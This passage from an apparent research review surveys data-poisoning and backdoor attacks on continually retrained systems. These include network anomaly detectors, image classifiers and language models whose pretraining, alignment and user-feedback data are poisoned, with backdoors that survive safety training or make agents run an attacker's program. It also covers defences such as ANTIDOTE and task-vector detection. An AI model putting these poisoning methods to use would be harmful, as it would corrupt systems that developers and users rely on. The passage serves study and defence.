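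The values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have a standard deviation of 1.6 and a MAD of 1. If an attacker changes the 2 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 45 but the MAD stays at 1. To push the MAD up without limit, an attacker would have to control about half the data.

No simple formula gives the direction with the highest MAD, so ANTIDOTE tries a grid of angles and repeatedly narrows the search around the best one. It also replaces the average c with a kind of median and sets the alarm threshold from the median and MAD of the residuals.

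On clean traffic, ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original detector. Against the locally informed single-week attack, it missed about half as many floods at any given level of chaff. The globally informed attack was the most effective against PCA but the least effective against ANTIDOTE. Nelson had optimised that chaff to defeat PCA, and the extra information was of little use against ANTIDOTE, which measures spread differently.

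ANTIDOTE also did better against the gradual attacks. With weekly growth of 1 or 2 per cent, it missed fewer than 20 per cent of floods after ten weeks. With growth of 5 or 15 per cent, the number of missed floods rose for a few weeks and then fell, because ANTIDOTE began to flag the larger doses as abnormal and exclude them from its next training set. In this case, retraining on new data helped the defender recover during the attack.

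But an attacker who could see the detector's decisions would not have kept raising the dose after that point. They could have launched the flood at the peak, or held the chaff just below the level that ANTIDOTE rejects. Nelson leaves the worst possible attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question. The simulated traffic also had no drift, so the test can't show whether ANTIDOTE would reject a rapid, genuine change in traffic as firmly as it rejects chaff.

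Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, are more pessimistic about filtering out unusual data, concluding that outlier detection alone cannot secure network coordinate systems. These systems give each computer a position on an imaginary map so that the distance between two computers predicts how long a message will take to travel between them. Other researchers had proposed protecting the systems by rejecting outlying reports. Chan-Tin and colleagues got past such filters with false reports that shifted the coordinates gradually, which did more damage than earlier attacks. ANTIDOTE's results don't contradict this, because it was tested against four fixed schedules, not against an attacker trying to stay just inside its limits.

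### Industrial detectors that were harder to poison

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tests gradual poisoning on detectors for industrial control systems, such as those in water-treatment plants. In these systems, a small computer called the controller reads sensors and operates pumps and valves. An attacker might fake a low water level so that the controller keeps filling a tank until it overflows.

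The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a sequence of sensor readings into a shorter code and tries to reconstruct the original. It learns from normal operation, so a large reconstruction error suggests that something is wrong. The plant's operators retrain it periodically on new readings to keep up with gradual physical changes, but only on readings that raised no alarm. An attacker who controls a sensor can therefore send slightly false readings, wait for the next retraining, and then send readings that are a little more false.

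Kravchik and Shabtai gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, including its current weights and the retraining schedule. They tested two poisoning methods. Interpolation creates poison in steps from normal readings towards the planned attack. Back-gradient optimisation works backwards through training to calculate which change in the poison would best hide the attack.

On synthetic signals, both methods could hide only attacks of certain types and sizes. Kravchik and Shabtai then used SWaT, a dataset recorded at a water-treatment testbed. The detector resisted poisoning for all ten SWaT attacks that were relevant to their threat model. They suggest that neural detectors that monitor physical processes may be more robust to poisoning than image classifiers or malware detectors.

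Their follow-up with Biggio, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), weakens that conclusion. It reports effective attacks using the same two kinds of method, on synthetic data and on data from a real testbed. The failure on SWaT in the first study is therefore better read as a result about one detector and one set of attacks than as a general property of autoencoders.

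### Why the results differ

The attacker's knowledge can't explain why the first industrial study still disagrees sharply with the network study. Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker could read the detector's weights but did much worse than Nelson's gradual attacker, who saw only one link. The two studies differ in several other ways.

| | Network detector (Nelson) | Industrial detector (Kravchik and Shabtai) |
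|---|---|---|
| Training data | Last week's traffic only | Existing data plus new readings |
| Poison | Extra traffic along one flow | False sensor readings, which the controller also receives |
| Attacker's view | Traffic on one link | Full knowledge of the detector |
| Measure of success | Share of floods missed | No alarms at all, on the planned attack or on clean data |

The industrial study's definition of a successful attack is much harder to meet. If a poisoned detector misses 70 per cent of floods, Nelson records a 70 per cent evasion rate. Kravchik and Shabtai count an attack as successful only if the whole attack sequence passes without an alarm and the attacker causes no false alarms on clean data. Under this definition, a detector could become much worse and still count as having resisted the poisoning.

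How much old data a detector keeps probably matters too. Nelson's detector discards data older than a week, so chaff can make up a large part of its training set. The industrial system adds new readings to its existing training set, which slows the attacker, as it does with Kloft and Laskov's detector.

The industrial attacker also has less freedom in choosing poison. A network attacker can send chaff traffic at any time, but a false water level has to be plausible given the readings from pumps, valves and other sensors. The controller also acts on the false level, so a reading meant only for the detector can switch on a pump and change the process the attacker is trying to imitate.

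The type of detector may matter less than it appears. An autoencoder with only linear layers, trained to minimise squared error, learns the same normal directions as PCA. The industrial detector can learn more complicated patterns, including how readings change over time, which might make it harder to mislead. To find out how much the detector type matters, researchers would have to run both detectors on the same data, with the same retraining rule, attacker and measure of success.

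### Changing the retraining interval

Nelson's detector retrains every week on one week of data. He notes that the attack does not require this period, which he chose partly because a week includes both weekdays and weekends. A detector trained only on Friday's traffic might treat ordinary Saturday traffic as an anomaly.

Retraining more often could speed up a gradual attack. Suppose a detector tolerates a 5 per cent rise in traffic each time it retrains, however often that is. Three rises then take three days with daily retraining, three weeks with weekly and about three months with monthly. Less frequent retraining gives the operator more time to notice the attack, but leaves the detector out of date for longer when normal traffic changes.

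A developer could instead retrain every day on the latest seven days of data. The attacker would get seven times as many chances to adjust, but each new day would supply only a seventh of the training data, so each retraining would change the detector less. The effect of the retraining interval therefore depends on the length of the training window, and in Nelson's experiments the two are always equal.

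An experiment on the retraining interval should vary only how often the detector retrains, and keep the window length, total chaff and flood date the same. It could also test each interval against an attacker who follows a fixed schedule and one who learns which chaff the detector rejected, to show whether frequent retraining makes that feedback more useful.

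## Experiments on neural networks updated task after task

Nelson's network detector discards its old parameters every week and retrains from scratch. Developers of large neural networks often use a warm start instead, continuing from the existing parameters, because it takes much less time. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) report in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* that AlexNet, an early image classifier, takes more than six days to train from scratch and an hour to fine-tune.

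A warm start carries old poison forward. Training a warm-started network on a poisoned new task can also damage its performance on older tasks whose data were clean, because the network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately, using image classifiers.

### How long a backdoor survives fine-tuning

Li and colleagues split the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs into halves. They trained a network on the first half and then fine-tuned it 15 times on the second. To imitate drift, they altered the images a little more before each update, rotating the digits by another 4 degrees and shifting the colours of the photographs. Without any updates, accuracy fell from 99 to 46 per cent on the digits and from 92 to 74 per cent on the photographs, so the developer had good reason to keep fine-tuning.

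The attacker could poison either the initial training set or the data for the first update, and by default controlled 10 per cent of that dataset. The attacker knew nothing about the network or the training settings. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of trigger: a patch (BadNets), a pattern blended into the whole image (Blend), and a slight warping of the image (WaNet). When planted in the initial model, each worked on at least 99 per cent of triggered images.

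A backdoor's survivability is the number of updates after the poisoning stops for which it still works on more than half of triggered images. If its success rate is 90, 70, 55 and 40 per cent after the first four clean updates, its survivability is 3. The cut-off of one half is a choice, and an attacker who can try several images might be content with 40 per cent.

All the backdoors weakened as clean updates continued. Those planted during initial training usually lasted longer than those planted during fine-tuning, and those with conspicuous triggers lasted longer than those with subtle ones. The backdoors faded sooner when drift was faster, because each update had to change the network more.

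The effect of the poison fraction was less expected. Li and colleagues prove a bound for networks whose loss is strongly convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The distance between the poisoned model and the clean one is at most

ε‖∇L(p)‖ / [εσ(p) + (1 − ε)σ(c)]

L(p) is the loss on poisoned examples, with its gradient taken at the clean model, and σ(p) and σ(c) are the minimum curvatures of the poisoned and clean losses. If both curvatures are 1, the bound is ε‖∇L(p)‖, so doubling the poison doubles the greatest possible distance. Fine-tuning on clean data then shrinks the distance roughly in proportion to 1/T after T steps, so more poison should take longer to remove.

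In the experiments, this was true only up to a certain poison fraction. Beyond that, survivability fell, eventually reaching zero for every trigger and both datasets. Li and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Perhaps a network trained on very little clean data changes so much at its first clean update that it loses the backdoor.

Warm starts are risky because a deep network's loss has many low points, and the model may keep the backdoor at some of them. The theory also leaves this out. It assumes a bowl-shaped loss with one lowest point, so enough clean training always leads to the same model as retraining from scratch.

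Raising the developer's learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced survivability to zero, but accuracy after 15 updates fell from 99 to 91 per cent on MNIST and from 92 to 60 per cent on CIFAR-10. Raising the rate from 0 to 0.5 and lowering it back to 0 within each update worked better. Most backdoors then failed after a single clean update, and accuracy was 99 per cent on MNIST and 91 per cent on CIFAR-10. Training for four times as long at the usual rate had much less effect.

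This schedule might not stop an attacker who keeps poisoning updates, because survivability counts only the updates after the poisoning ends. Li and colleagues confirmed that a backdoor stays in place if the attacker poisons enough of every update. Poisoning two or five updates instead of one usually made the backdoor last longer afterwards.

A fading backdoor can also be harder to find. Neural Cleanse, a detection tool, searches for a small image change that makes the network put every image in the same class. An anomaly score above 2 suggests a backdoor. The BadNets backdoor scored 3.13 in the initial CIFAR-10 model but only 1.00 after fine-tuning. When the tool was set to look for weaker backdoors, it also flagged clean models.

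### Backdoors built to last

Whether clean training removes a backdoor depends on the same kind of gradient product that Pang and colleagues' accumulative attack exploits. Here the gradients are of the loss on clean data and the loss on triggered images that carry the attacker's chosen label. A clean update weakens the backdoor if the gradients point in opposing directions, leaves it unchanged if they are at right angles, and strengthens it if they point in similar directions. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) applies this reasoning to language-model agents, in which some backdoors survived two further stages of training.

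A backdoor should therefore last longer if it is stored in weights that later training changes little. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, looked for such weights by training a network on five tasks in turn, each with two CIFAR-10 classes. After the first task, they selected the 200 neurons that mattered most to it and 200 others at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and those of the random ones by 0.36. The tasks relied on mostly different neurons, which overlapped by at most 6.4 per cent.

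Their "latent task backdoor" uses this stability. The attacker controls the training of a single task and does the following:

1. Rank the neurons by how sensitive the task's loss is to each one.
2. Take the top 2 per cent, and choose 70 or 90 per cent of those, depending on the learning method.
3. Train on triggered images while adding a small amount to the weights of the chosen neurons, keeping the loss on clean images low.

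Guo and colleagues tested a backdoor on six continual-learning methods, using three datasets and two types of network. They put a fixed trigger on 5 per cent of the first task's images and left all later tasks clean. The backdoor still succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on average, and its lowest success rate was 82 per cent. The average fall in accuracy on clean images was at most about 5 per cent in each group of methods. When they put the backdoor in randomly chosen neurons instead, it failed from the second task onwards.

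Ordinary backdoors faded in the same setting. In one example, the attacker wanted the network to classify a photograph of a dog as a cat. A trigger planted without changing any labels failed at the second task, the BadNets trigger failed at the third, and a trigger that varied between images failed at the fourth.

Guo and colleagues also describe a "blind task backdoor", in which the attacker tampers with the code that calculates the loss. It averaged 92 per cent success in one test, compared with 73 to 75 per cent for the three ordinary attacks. The developer runs the tampered code for every task, so the code can plant the backdoor again each time. The attack's success is therefore evidence of the effect of repeated access rather than of how long an old backdoor survives.

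Li's attacker only supplies data, but both of these attackers do more than that. The latent attack is a realistic threat when a developer builds on a model that someone else trained, but someone who can only submit images cannot choose which neurons will store the trigger.

### How a new task damages old ones

When a network trains on a new task, gradient descent lowers the loss only on that task's data. This loss doesn't penalize parameter changes that hurt performance on earlier tasks, so that performance can collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

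Regularization methods reduce it with a penalty on distance from the old parameters, as in the methods to which Hu and Duan's limits apply. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) weights the penalty by each parameter's importance and minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F(i)[θ(i) − θ₀(i)]²

Here L is the loss on the new task, θ₀ is the parameters' values before training on that task, and F(i) estimates how much the earlier tasks depend on parameter i. A larger λ protects old tasks better but makes new ones harder to learn. Synaptic Intelligence (SI) uses a similar penalty but estimates importance during training.

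The EWC penalty doesn't distinguish well between harmful and harmless changes. Suppose an old task needs two parameters with the same F to sum to 0. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 does no harm because the sum stays at 0, but raising both by 1 changes the sum to 2. The penalty is the same in both cases, so an attacker who can influence the direction of the update can do damage without increasing the penalty.

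### Attackers who can read the model

In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) give the attacker the current model and the data from all five tasks. The attacker tries to make the network forget one chosen earlier task by adding faint noise to the last task's images, the only data it may poison.

A second neural network produces the noise. To train it, the attacker simulates the victim's training on the noisy images, including the regularization penalty, and adjusts the noise to raise the loss on the target task. An extra term keeps the victim's outputs on the other old tasks close to what they were.

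The clearest results come from permuted MNIST, in which each task contains the same digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. The attacker targets the first of five tasks, and the table gives accuracy after the network has learned all five.

| Method and data | Task 1 (target) | Task 2 | Task 5 (poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, clean | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| EWC, random noise | 87% | 94% | 96% |
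| EWC, attack | 60% | 93% | 96% |
| SI, clean | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| SI, random noise | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| SI, attack | 52% | 94% | 96% |

A developer who looked only at the new task would see nothing wrong. Han and colleagues point out that developers who delete old data for privacy or storage reasons cannot check the old tasks directly. Even a small test set kept for each task would reveal a drop from 90 to 60 per cent.

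The attack's results are less convincing on split MNIST, where each task contains two digits. There, EWC's accuracy on the third task was only 13 per cent without any attack, and accuracy on the untargeted tasks rose or fell unpredictably.

*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker does not need the old data. The attacker in this paper has the current model and the clean data for the newest task, but doesn't know which continual-learning method the developer uses. The attack first reconstructs rough substitutes for the old training images by searching for inputs that the model confidently assigns to each old class. It then adds noise to the new images, designed so that training on them raises the model's loss on those substitutes.

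Abbasi and colleagues split the 100 image classes in CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and poisoned only the last. They tested a "reckless" attacker, who tries only to damage accuracy on old tasks, and a "cautious" one, who also tries to preserve accuracy on the new task. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on the nine old tasks, measured from when the network first learned each one. The table shows forgetting in percentage points for five regularization methods, with noise of up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

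| Method | Clean data | Random noise | Cautious attack | Reckless attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 5.2 | 12.2 | 24.7 | 29.1 |
| AFEC | 2.9 | 14.4 | 24.2 | 24.6 |
| ANCL | 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 30.4 |
| MAS | 1.8 | 9.6 | 22.8 | 17.9 |
| RWALK | 6.0 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 21.6 |

The attacks also reduced accuracy on the new task. With EWC, accuracy on that task's clean test images fell from 68 per cent to 42 per cent under the cautious attack and to 26 per cent under the reckless one. The effects were milder with a smaller noise limit of 0.1, at which the cautious attack caused 9.5 points of forgetting.

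The random-noise column gives a rough idea of how much access to the model helps an attacker, because an attacker could add random noise without access. For EWC, the designed noise caused at least twice as much forgetting as random noise. For RWALK, random noise did more damage than the reckless attack. But the comparison probably overstates how much access helps, since an attacker without it can choose something more harmful than random noise.

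Deleting the old data gave little protection in these tests. The attack on EWC caused 28.8 points of forgetting with the better reconstructions and 28.2 with the real old images. Increasing λ weakened the attack slightly but made the network considerably worse overall.

### One blind injection

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, study a much less informed attacker, who sees the data for one task and nothing else. The attacker has no access to the model or to earlier and later tasks, and poisons the data once. (Pawlak and colleagues published the conference version in 2026.)

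The attacker blurs images but leaves their labels correct. One version blurs every image in the task. The other, called "bait", blurs only half of the classes, so the network can tell the classes apart by sharpness instead of learning what the objects look like.

The main tests use Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which keeps no old images but trains the network to give the same answers about old classes on the new images as it did before. At test time the network must choose among all the classes it has seen, without being told which task an image belongs to. The first table shows accuracy after five CIFAR-10 tasks of two classes each, when the attacker poisons only the third task.

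| LwF on CIFAR-10 | Tasks 1–2 | Task 3 (poisoned) | Tasks 4–5 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 62% | 50% | 64% | 61% |
| Both classes blurred | 59% | 40% | 65% | 58% |
| One class blurred (bait) | 44% | 42% | 50% | 46% |

The bait attack lowered accuracy by about 18 points on the old tasks and 14 on later ones, although the data for both was entirely clean. The harm remained after two more rounds of clean training. In one example Pawlak and colleagues examined, the network almost never chose the blurred class and chose the sharp one far too often. That error affects every task because ordinary test images are sharp.

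This outcome differs from Li's fading backdoors. In Li's experiments, every update contained clean examples of all ten classes, so the network kept relearning the right answers. Here the later tasks contain none of the earlier classes, so nothing in them corrects the damage. Zhao and colleagues call continually updated models more resistant to traditional poisoning, which fits the backdoor results but not this result.

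On CIFAR-100, Pawlak and colleagues used a first task of 50 classes followed by five tasks of ten, and poisoned the fourth task. The reported averages imply that blurring all ten classes lowered accuracy by about 13 points on earlier tasks but only 1 point on later ones. The bait attack lowered accuracy on both by about 7 points. LwF may be vulnerable to the full blur because it preserves the old model's outputs only on the new task's images, which are all blurred.

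The attacker needs little information but must control much of the data in a task. Blurring 80 per cent of the images in the chosen classes did much less damage than blurring all of them. The bait attack on CIFAR-100 poisons only 5 per cent of the whole stream, but this amounts to half of one task. A company that buys a complete batch from one supplier might face such an attacker, but a service that mixes data from thousands of users probably would not.

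The evidence is also weaker for EWC than for LwF. With clean data, EWC averaged only 18 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in this harder setting. Blurring both classes left that average almost unchanged, and accuracy on the first two tasks rose.

### Detecting the poisoned task

A developer might hope to notice poison by testing the network on some held-out data from the new task. But if the supplier has blurred the whole batch, the test images are blurred too, and the network does reasonably well on them. Pawlak and colleagues therefore propose looking at how training changes the network:

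1. Save the model, run the new task's images through it, and record the average activity in each layer.
2. Train on the task and record the activity again.
3. Measure the change in each layer and add up the changes from the first layer to the last.
4. If the total rises more steeply than it did for an early task known to be clean, restore the saved model and skip the new task.

They call this detection with task vectors. A task vector is normally the difference between a model's parameters before and after training, but their published algorithm compares activity.

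The threshold is based on the spread of scores from several training runs on the clean task, each with a different random starting point. The table gives results for three thresholds on CIFAR-100, including false-alarm rates calculated from the reported totals.

| Threshold | Full-blur attacks caught | Bait attacks caught | Clean tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest clean score | 80% | 60% | 2% |
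| 90th percentile | 85% | 70% | 2% |
| 75th percentile | 95% | 80% | 20% |

Pawlak and colleagues say that 92 per cent of their test tasks were clean, but the reported accuracies fit a test of 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks. If so, the 2 per cent false-alarm rate comes from a single clean task flagged as poisoned and could easily be wrong.

If these rates hold, a developer who processes 1,000 tasks, 80 of which contain the bait attack, would catch 56 attacks with the 90th-percentile threshold, miss 24 and reject about 20 clean tasks. The 75th-percentile threshold would catch 64 attacks but reject 184 clean tasks, so the network would never learn the classes in them. The attacker in these tests did not try to avoid detection.

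### Keeping the old data

Pawlak and colleagues gave the same blurred images to networks whose developers keep data from earlier tasks. In joint training, the developer stores every task's data and trains on all of it together. *LibContinual* (2025) describes replay methods as storing a small sample of old examples in a memory buffer and training on it alongside each new task. The table again shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the replay buffer holds 2,000 examples.

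| Method and attack on task 3 | Tasks 1–2 | Task 3 | Tasks 4–5 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, clean | 93% | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| Joint, both classes blurred | 94% | 0% | 93% | 75% |
| Joint, bait | 94% | 46% | 93% | 84% |
| Replay, clean | 74% | 75% | 86% | 79% |
| Replay, both classes blurred | 75% | 0% | 87% | 65% |
| Replay, bait | 74% | 35% | 87% | 71% |

(The 35 per cent comes from the other averages in its row.)

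Training on old data as well protected the other tasks almost completely, but the poisoned task did worse, probably because a network that sees sharp and blurred images together learns that only the classes from task 3 are blurred. When the attacker blurred both classes, joint training lost 18 points of overall accuracy and LwF lost only 3, but the poisoned joint network was still more accurate than the clean LwF one. Pawlak and colleagues conclude that poisoning is more severe in continual learning, which is true of the damage to other tasks but not always of the total damage.

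The replay result also depends on the buffer being clean when the poisoned task arrives, an assumption Pawlak and colleagues call unrealistic. An attacker might target the buffer itself. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) considers an attacker who changes the labels of stored network traffic, and warns that corrupting the buffer once affects all later training. The attacker in its simulation has more access than a single corruption requires, because it flips the labels again each time the developer rebuilds the buffer.

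Replaying clean data can even preserve a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a backdoor in a small language model worked 67 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on different tasks without old data, and 100 per cent of the time when the developer also replayed clean examples from the original task. The attacker designed the trigger so that its gradient resembled that of the clean task, and training on that task therefore reinforced the backdoor. Replay also raised accuracy on the original task from 81 to 88 per cent, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have considered replay an improvement.

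### Resetting the parameters

Joint training keeps more data than LwF, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a warm start. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) tests this effect more directly by retraining a poisoned language model on the same dataset with the poison removed. Continuing from the poisoned parameters did not remove the backdoor well. When the developer first restored one group of layers to their pre-poisoning values and retrained only those layers, the backdoor's success rate fell from 90 to 27 per cent. The restored layers held about two thirds of the model's parameters.

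This kind of reset requires a clean earlier copy of the model and a dataset without the poison. *Potion* (2024) studies cases where the developer has identified only some of the poisoned examples. Retraining from scratch without those examples removed 41 per cent of the poison, because the new model still learned from the unidentified ones. The paper's own method, which adjusts the existing model to undo the influence of the known poison, removed 94 per cent. Retraining can therefore be less effective than repairing the existing model if the dataset still contains poison.

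Retraining from scratch may help even when the data isn't poisoned. *Step Out and Seek Around* (2024) cites earlier work in which networks that continued from a model trained on part of the data were less accurate than networks trained from random parameters. No attacker was involved, so a developer comparing the two approaches should measure how each performs on clean data before attributing any difference to poison.

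## Experiments on language models with refreshed text and user feedback

Developers update large language models with two kinds of data. The first is text, mostly from the public web, which they use to pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Because pretraining is expensive, a developer may wait many months before repeating it on newer text. The second is feedback on the model's answers, from paid raters and from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Developers can use this feedback in the next update of a model already in use. An attacker who plants web pages might therefore wait a year to see any effect, while one who votes on answers might see an effect within weeks.

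Researchers have tested attacks through both kinds of data, but nearly always with poison chosen before training began.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They usually used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models received more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in all, including some with half or double the usual amount of clean text.

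The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, regardless of model size. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The result changed little between these models, although the poison fraction was more than 20 times smaller for the largest.

More clean data reduces the displacement in a running average or an anomaly detector, but it probably does little to correct what a language model has learned about a trigger, because clean text almost never contains it. So a developer who retrains from scratch on a growing archive can't rely on dilution to weaken a backdoor. Poison can also build up in the archive. An attacker who adds 100 documents before each refresh would probably fail at first, but the archive would hold 300 by the third refresh. Nobody seems to have tested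 this schedule.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chatbot model, to obey harmful requests that contain a trigger. A formula they fitted to the results gives the attack's success rate as

0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

where n is the size of the fine-tuning dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 70 per cent, this works out at about 23 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 27 in a dataset of 100,000. An automated search produced the formula, and others might fit nearly as well, so it is safest to use it only within that range.

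### Early, late or spread out

To test whether the timing of poisoning during pretraining matters, Souly and colleagues took copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and just before the end. They trained each copy on batches of only poisoned text, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At the same learning rate, the backdoor worked well after four batches in all three copies, so the clean text a model had already seen did not protect it.

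Four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. The planted behaviours differ, but concentrating the poison may also have made it less effective. In other tests on Pythia, the attacker needed more examples when each batch contained a higher share of poison. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. If so, scattering poisoned documents across the training text works better than concentrating them in a few batches.

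The order mattered more in fine-tuning. The table summarises tests on the Llama model with 1,000 or 10,000 examples.

| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Learning rate falls steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Spread at random | Most effective | Most effective |
| All at the start | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |
| All at the end | Effective with about 100 examples or more | Ineffective |

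As in Wang and Chaudhuri's small classifiers, the falling learning rate weakened poison added late in training. It is harder to explain why, at a constant learning rate, 20 poisoned examples could plant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning somehow makes the behaviour harder to learn.

Mixing poison with up to 100,000 clean examples barely weakened the attack, but fine-tuning on about 100,000 clean examples after the poison reduced its success to nearly zero. Warm-starting from a poisoned model and training on clean data may therefore remove a backdoor that would survive retraining from scratch on the whole archive. One would expect the reverse from averages, where old poison fades from the archive too.

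Relying on this would be risky, though. In the Pythia tests, further clean pretraining weakened the backdoor only slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The rate also depended on how the poison had been mixed in. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

An attacker can also time the poisoning to when developers collect text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that someone who edits Wikipedia shortly before its regular snapshots could alter 6.5 per cent of the English edition. This attacker has to predict the snapshot dates but doesn't need to observe any model.

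### What survives alignment training

After pretraining, a developer usually fine-tunes the model on example answers and then trains it on preferences between pairs of answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model directly to favour the preferred answers. An older approach trains a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, then uses an algorithm such as PPO to train the language model to increase the predicted reward. These stages are often called alignment training because they are meant to make the model helpful and safe.

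Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which were poison placed at random positions. They then fine-tuned the models and applied DPO, both on clean data.

| Planted behaviour | After alignment training |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Up to 100 per cent of responses |
| Repeating a confidential prompt after a trigger | Survived, and leaked more text than a hand-written attack in models above 1 billion parameters |
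| Favouring a chosen product or a false fact, with no trigger | Survived |
| Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent increase |

Safety training most directly opposes the last behaviour, because it includes many harmful requests with safe answers but nothing about gibberish or comparisons between printers. This probably explains much of the difference. However, the trigger still disrupted the models' answers to harmful requests, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues think more capable models might have learned to comply.

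The gibberish attack persisted when they cut the poison to 0.001 per cent. That is a million tokens, about twice as many as in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues, so the two studies roughly agree on how much poison is enough.

Souly and colleagues tested a simplified form of alignment by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the German-switching backdoor. The same kind of training nearly eliminated it in Pythia. But this test is easy for the defender, who already knows what behaviour to train against. Souly and colleagues say their work does not establish whether backdoors survive realistic alignment.

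More recent evidence is worse for defenders. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining text, at a rate of 0.1 per cent, and followed it with three stages of clean training. The last stage used GRPO to reward the agent for completing tasks that a program could check.

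When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the attack on the largest model (4 billion parameters) succeeded on 92.0 per cent of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after DPO and 92.7 per cent after GRPO. It succeeded on 51.9 per cent with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the success rate reached only 10.5 per cent in the largest model. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the risk on a single attempt is lower. Poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

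Clean preference training can also weaken a backdoor without removing it. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that DPO on 10,000 mathematical examples lowered the success rate of an attack on a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model, but the rate stayed above 50 per cent and the model became worse at its normal work. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, changing the order of later clean tasks did not significantly affect a backdoor designed to last.

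### Poisoning more than one stage

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an attacker act at several stages of one model's training. The attacker wanted the model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Before preference training, poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2 per cent) made the attack succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Clean DPO or clean PPO then reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

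The table gives the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters when the attacker could also reverse some of the preferences used in DPO.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preferences poisoned | Success after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed budget across both stages works better than using it all on one. However, the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so the same percentage is a different number of examples in each. The gain over poisoning only the preferences is also small, about seven points.

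The result for PPO is stronger. Reversing 5 per cent of the preferences used to train the reward model had almost no effect by itself, but combined with earlier poison it revived the backdoor in the larger models, though not in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. A test after clean alignment may therefore miss a backdoor that later poison can revive. A clean DPO stage between the two poisoned ones largely prevented the backdoor's return, so the number of clean stages matters as well as the amount of poison.

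The attacker followed a schedule and never examined the model between stages. These were also all stages of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens over several releases.

### What an ordinary user can do with votes

In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has only the powers of an ordinary user, who can choose prompts and vote on the model's answers but not write them. The attacker uses prompts that sometimes produce a false statement, then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the true ones.

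Most of the tests used Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and KTO, a training method that learns from single votes. The main dataset had 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were poisoned. After one training run, the researchers had the model choose between a true and a false answer to each question. For questions about an invented animal, the share of false choices rose from 5 per cent to between 51 and 65 per cent, depending on the prompts. For fake financial news, it rose from 34 to 80.7 per cent.

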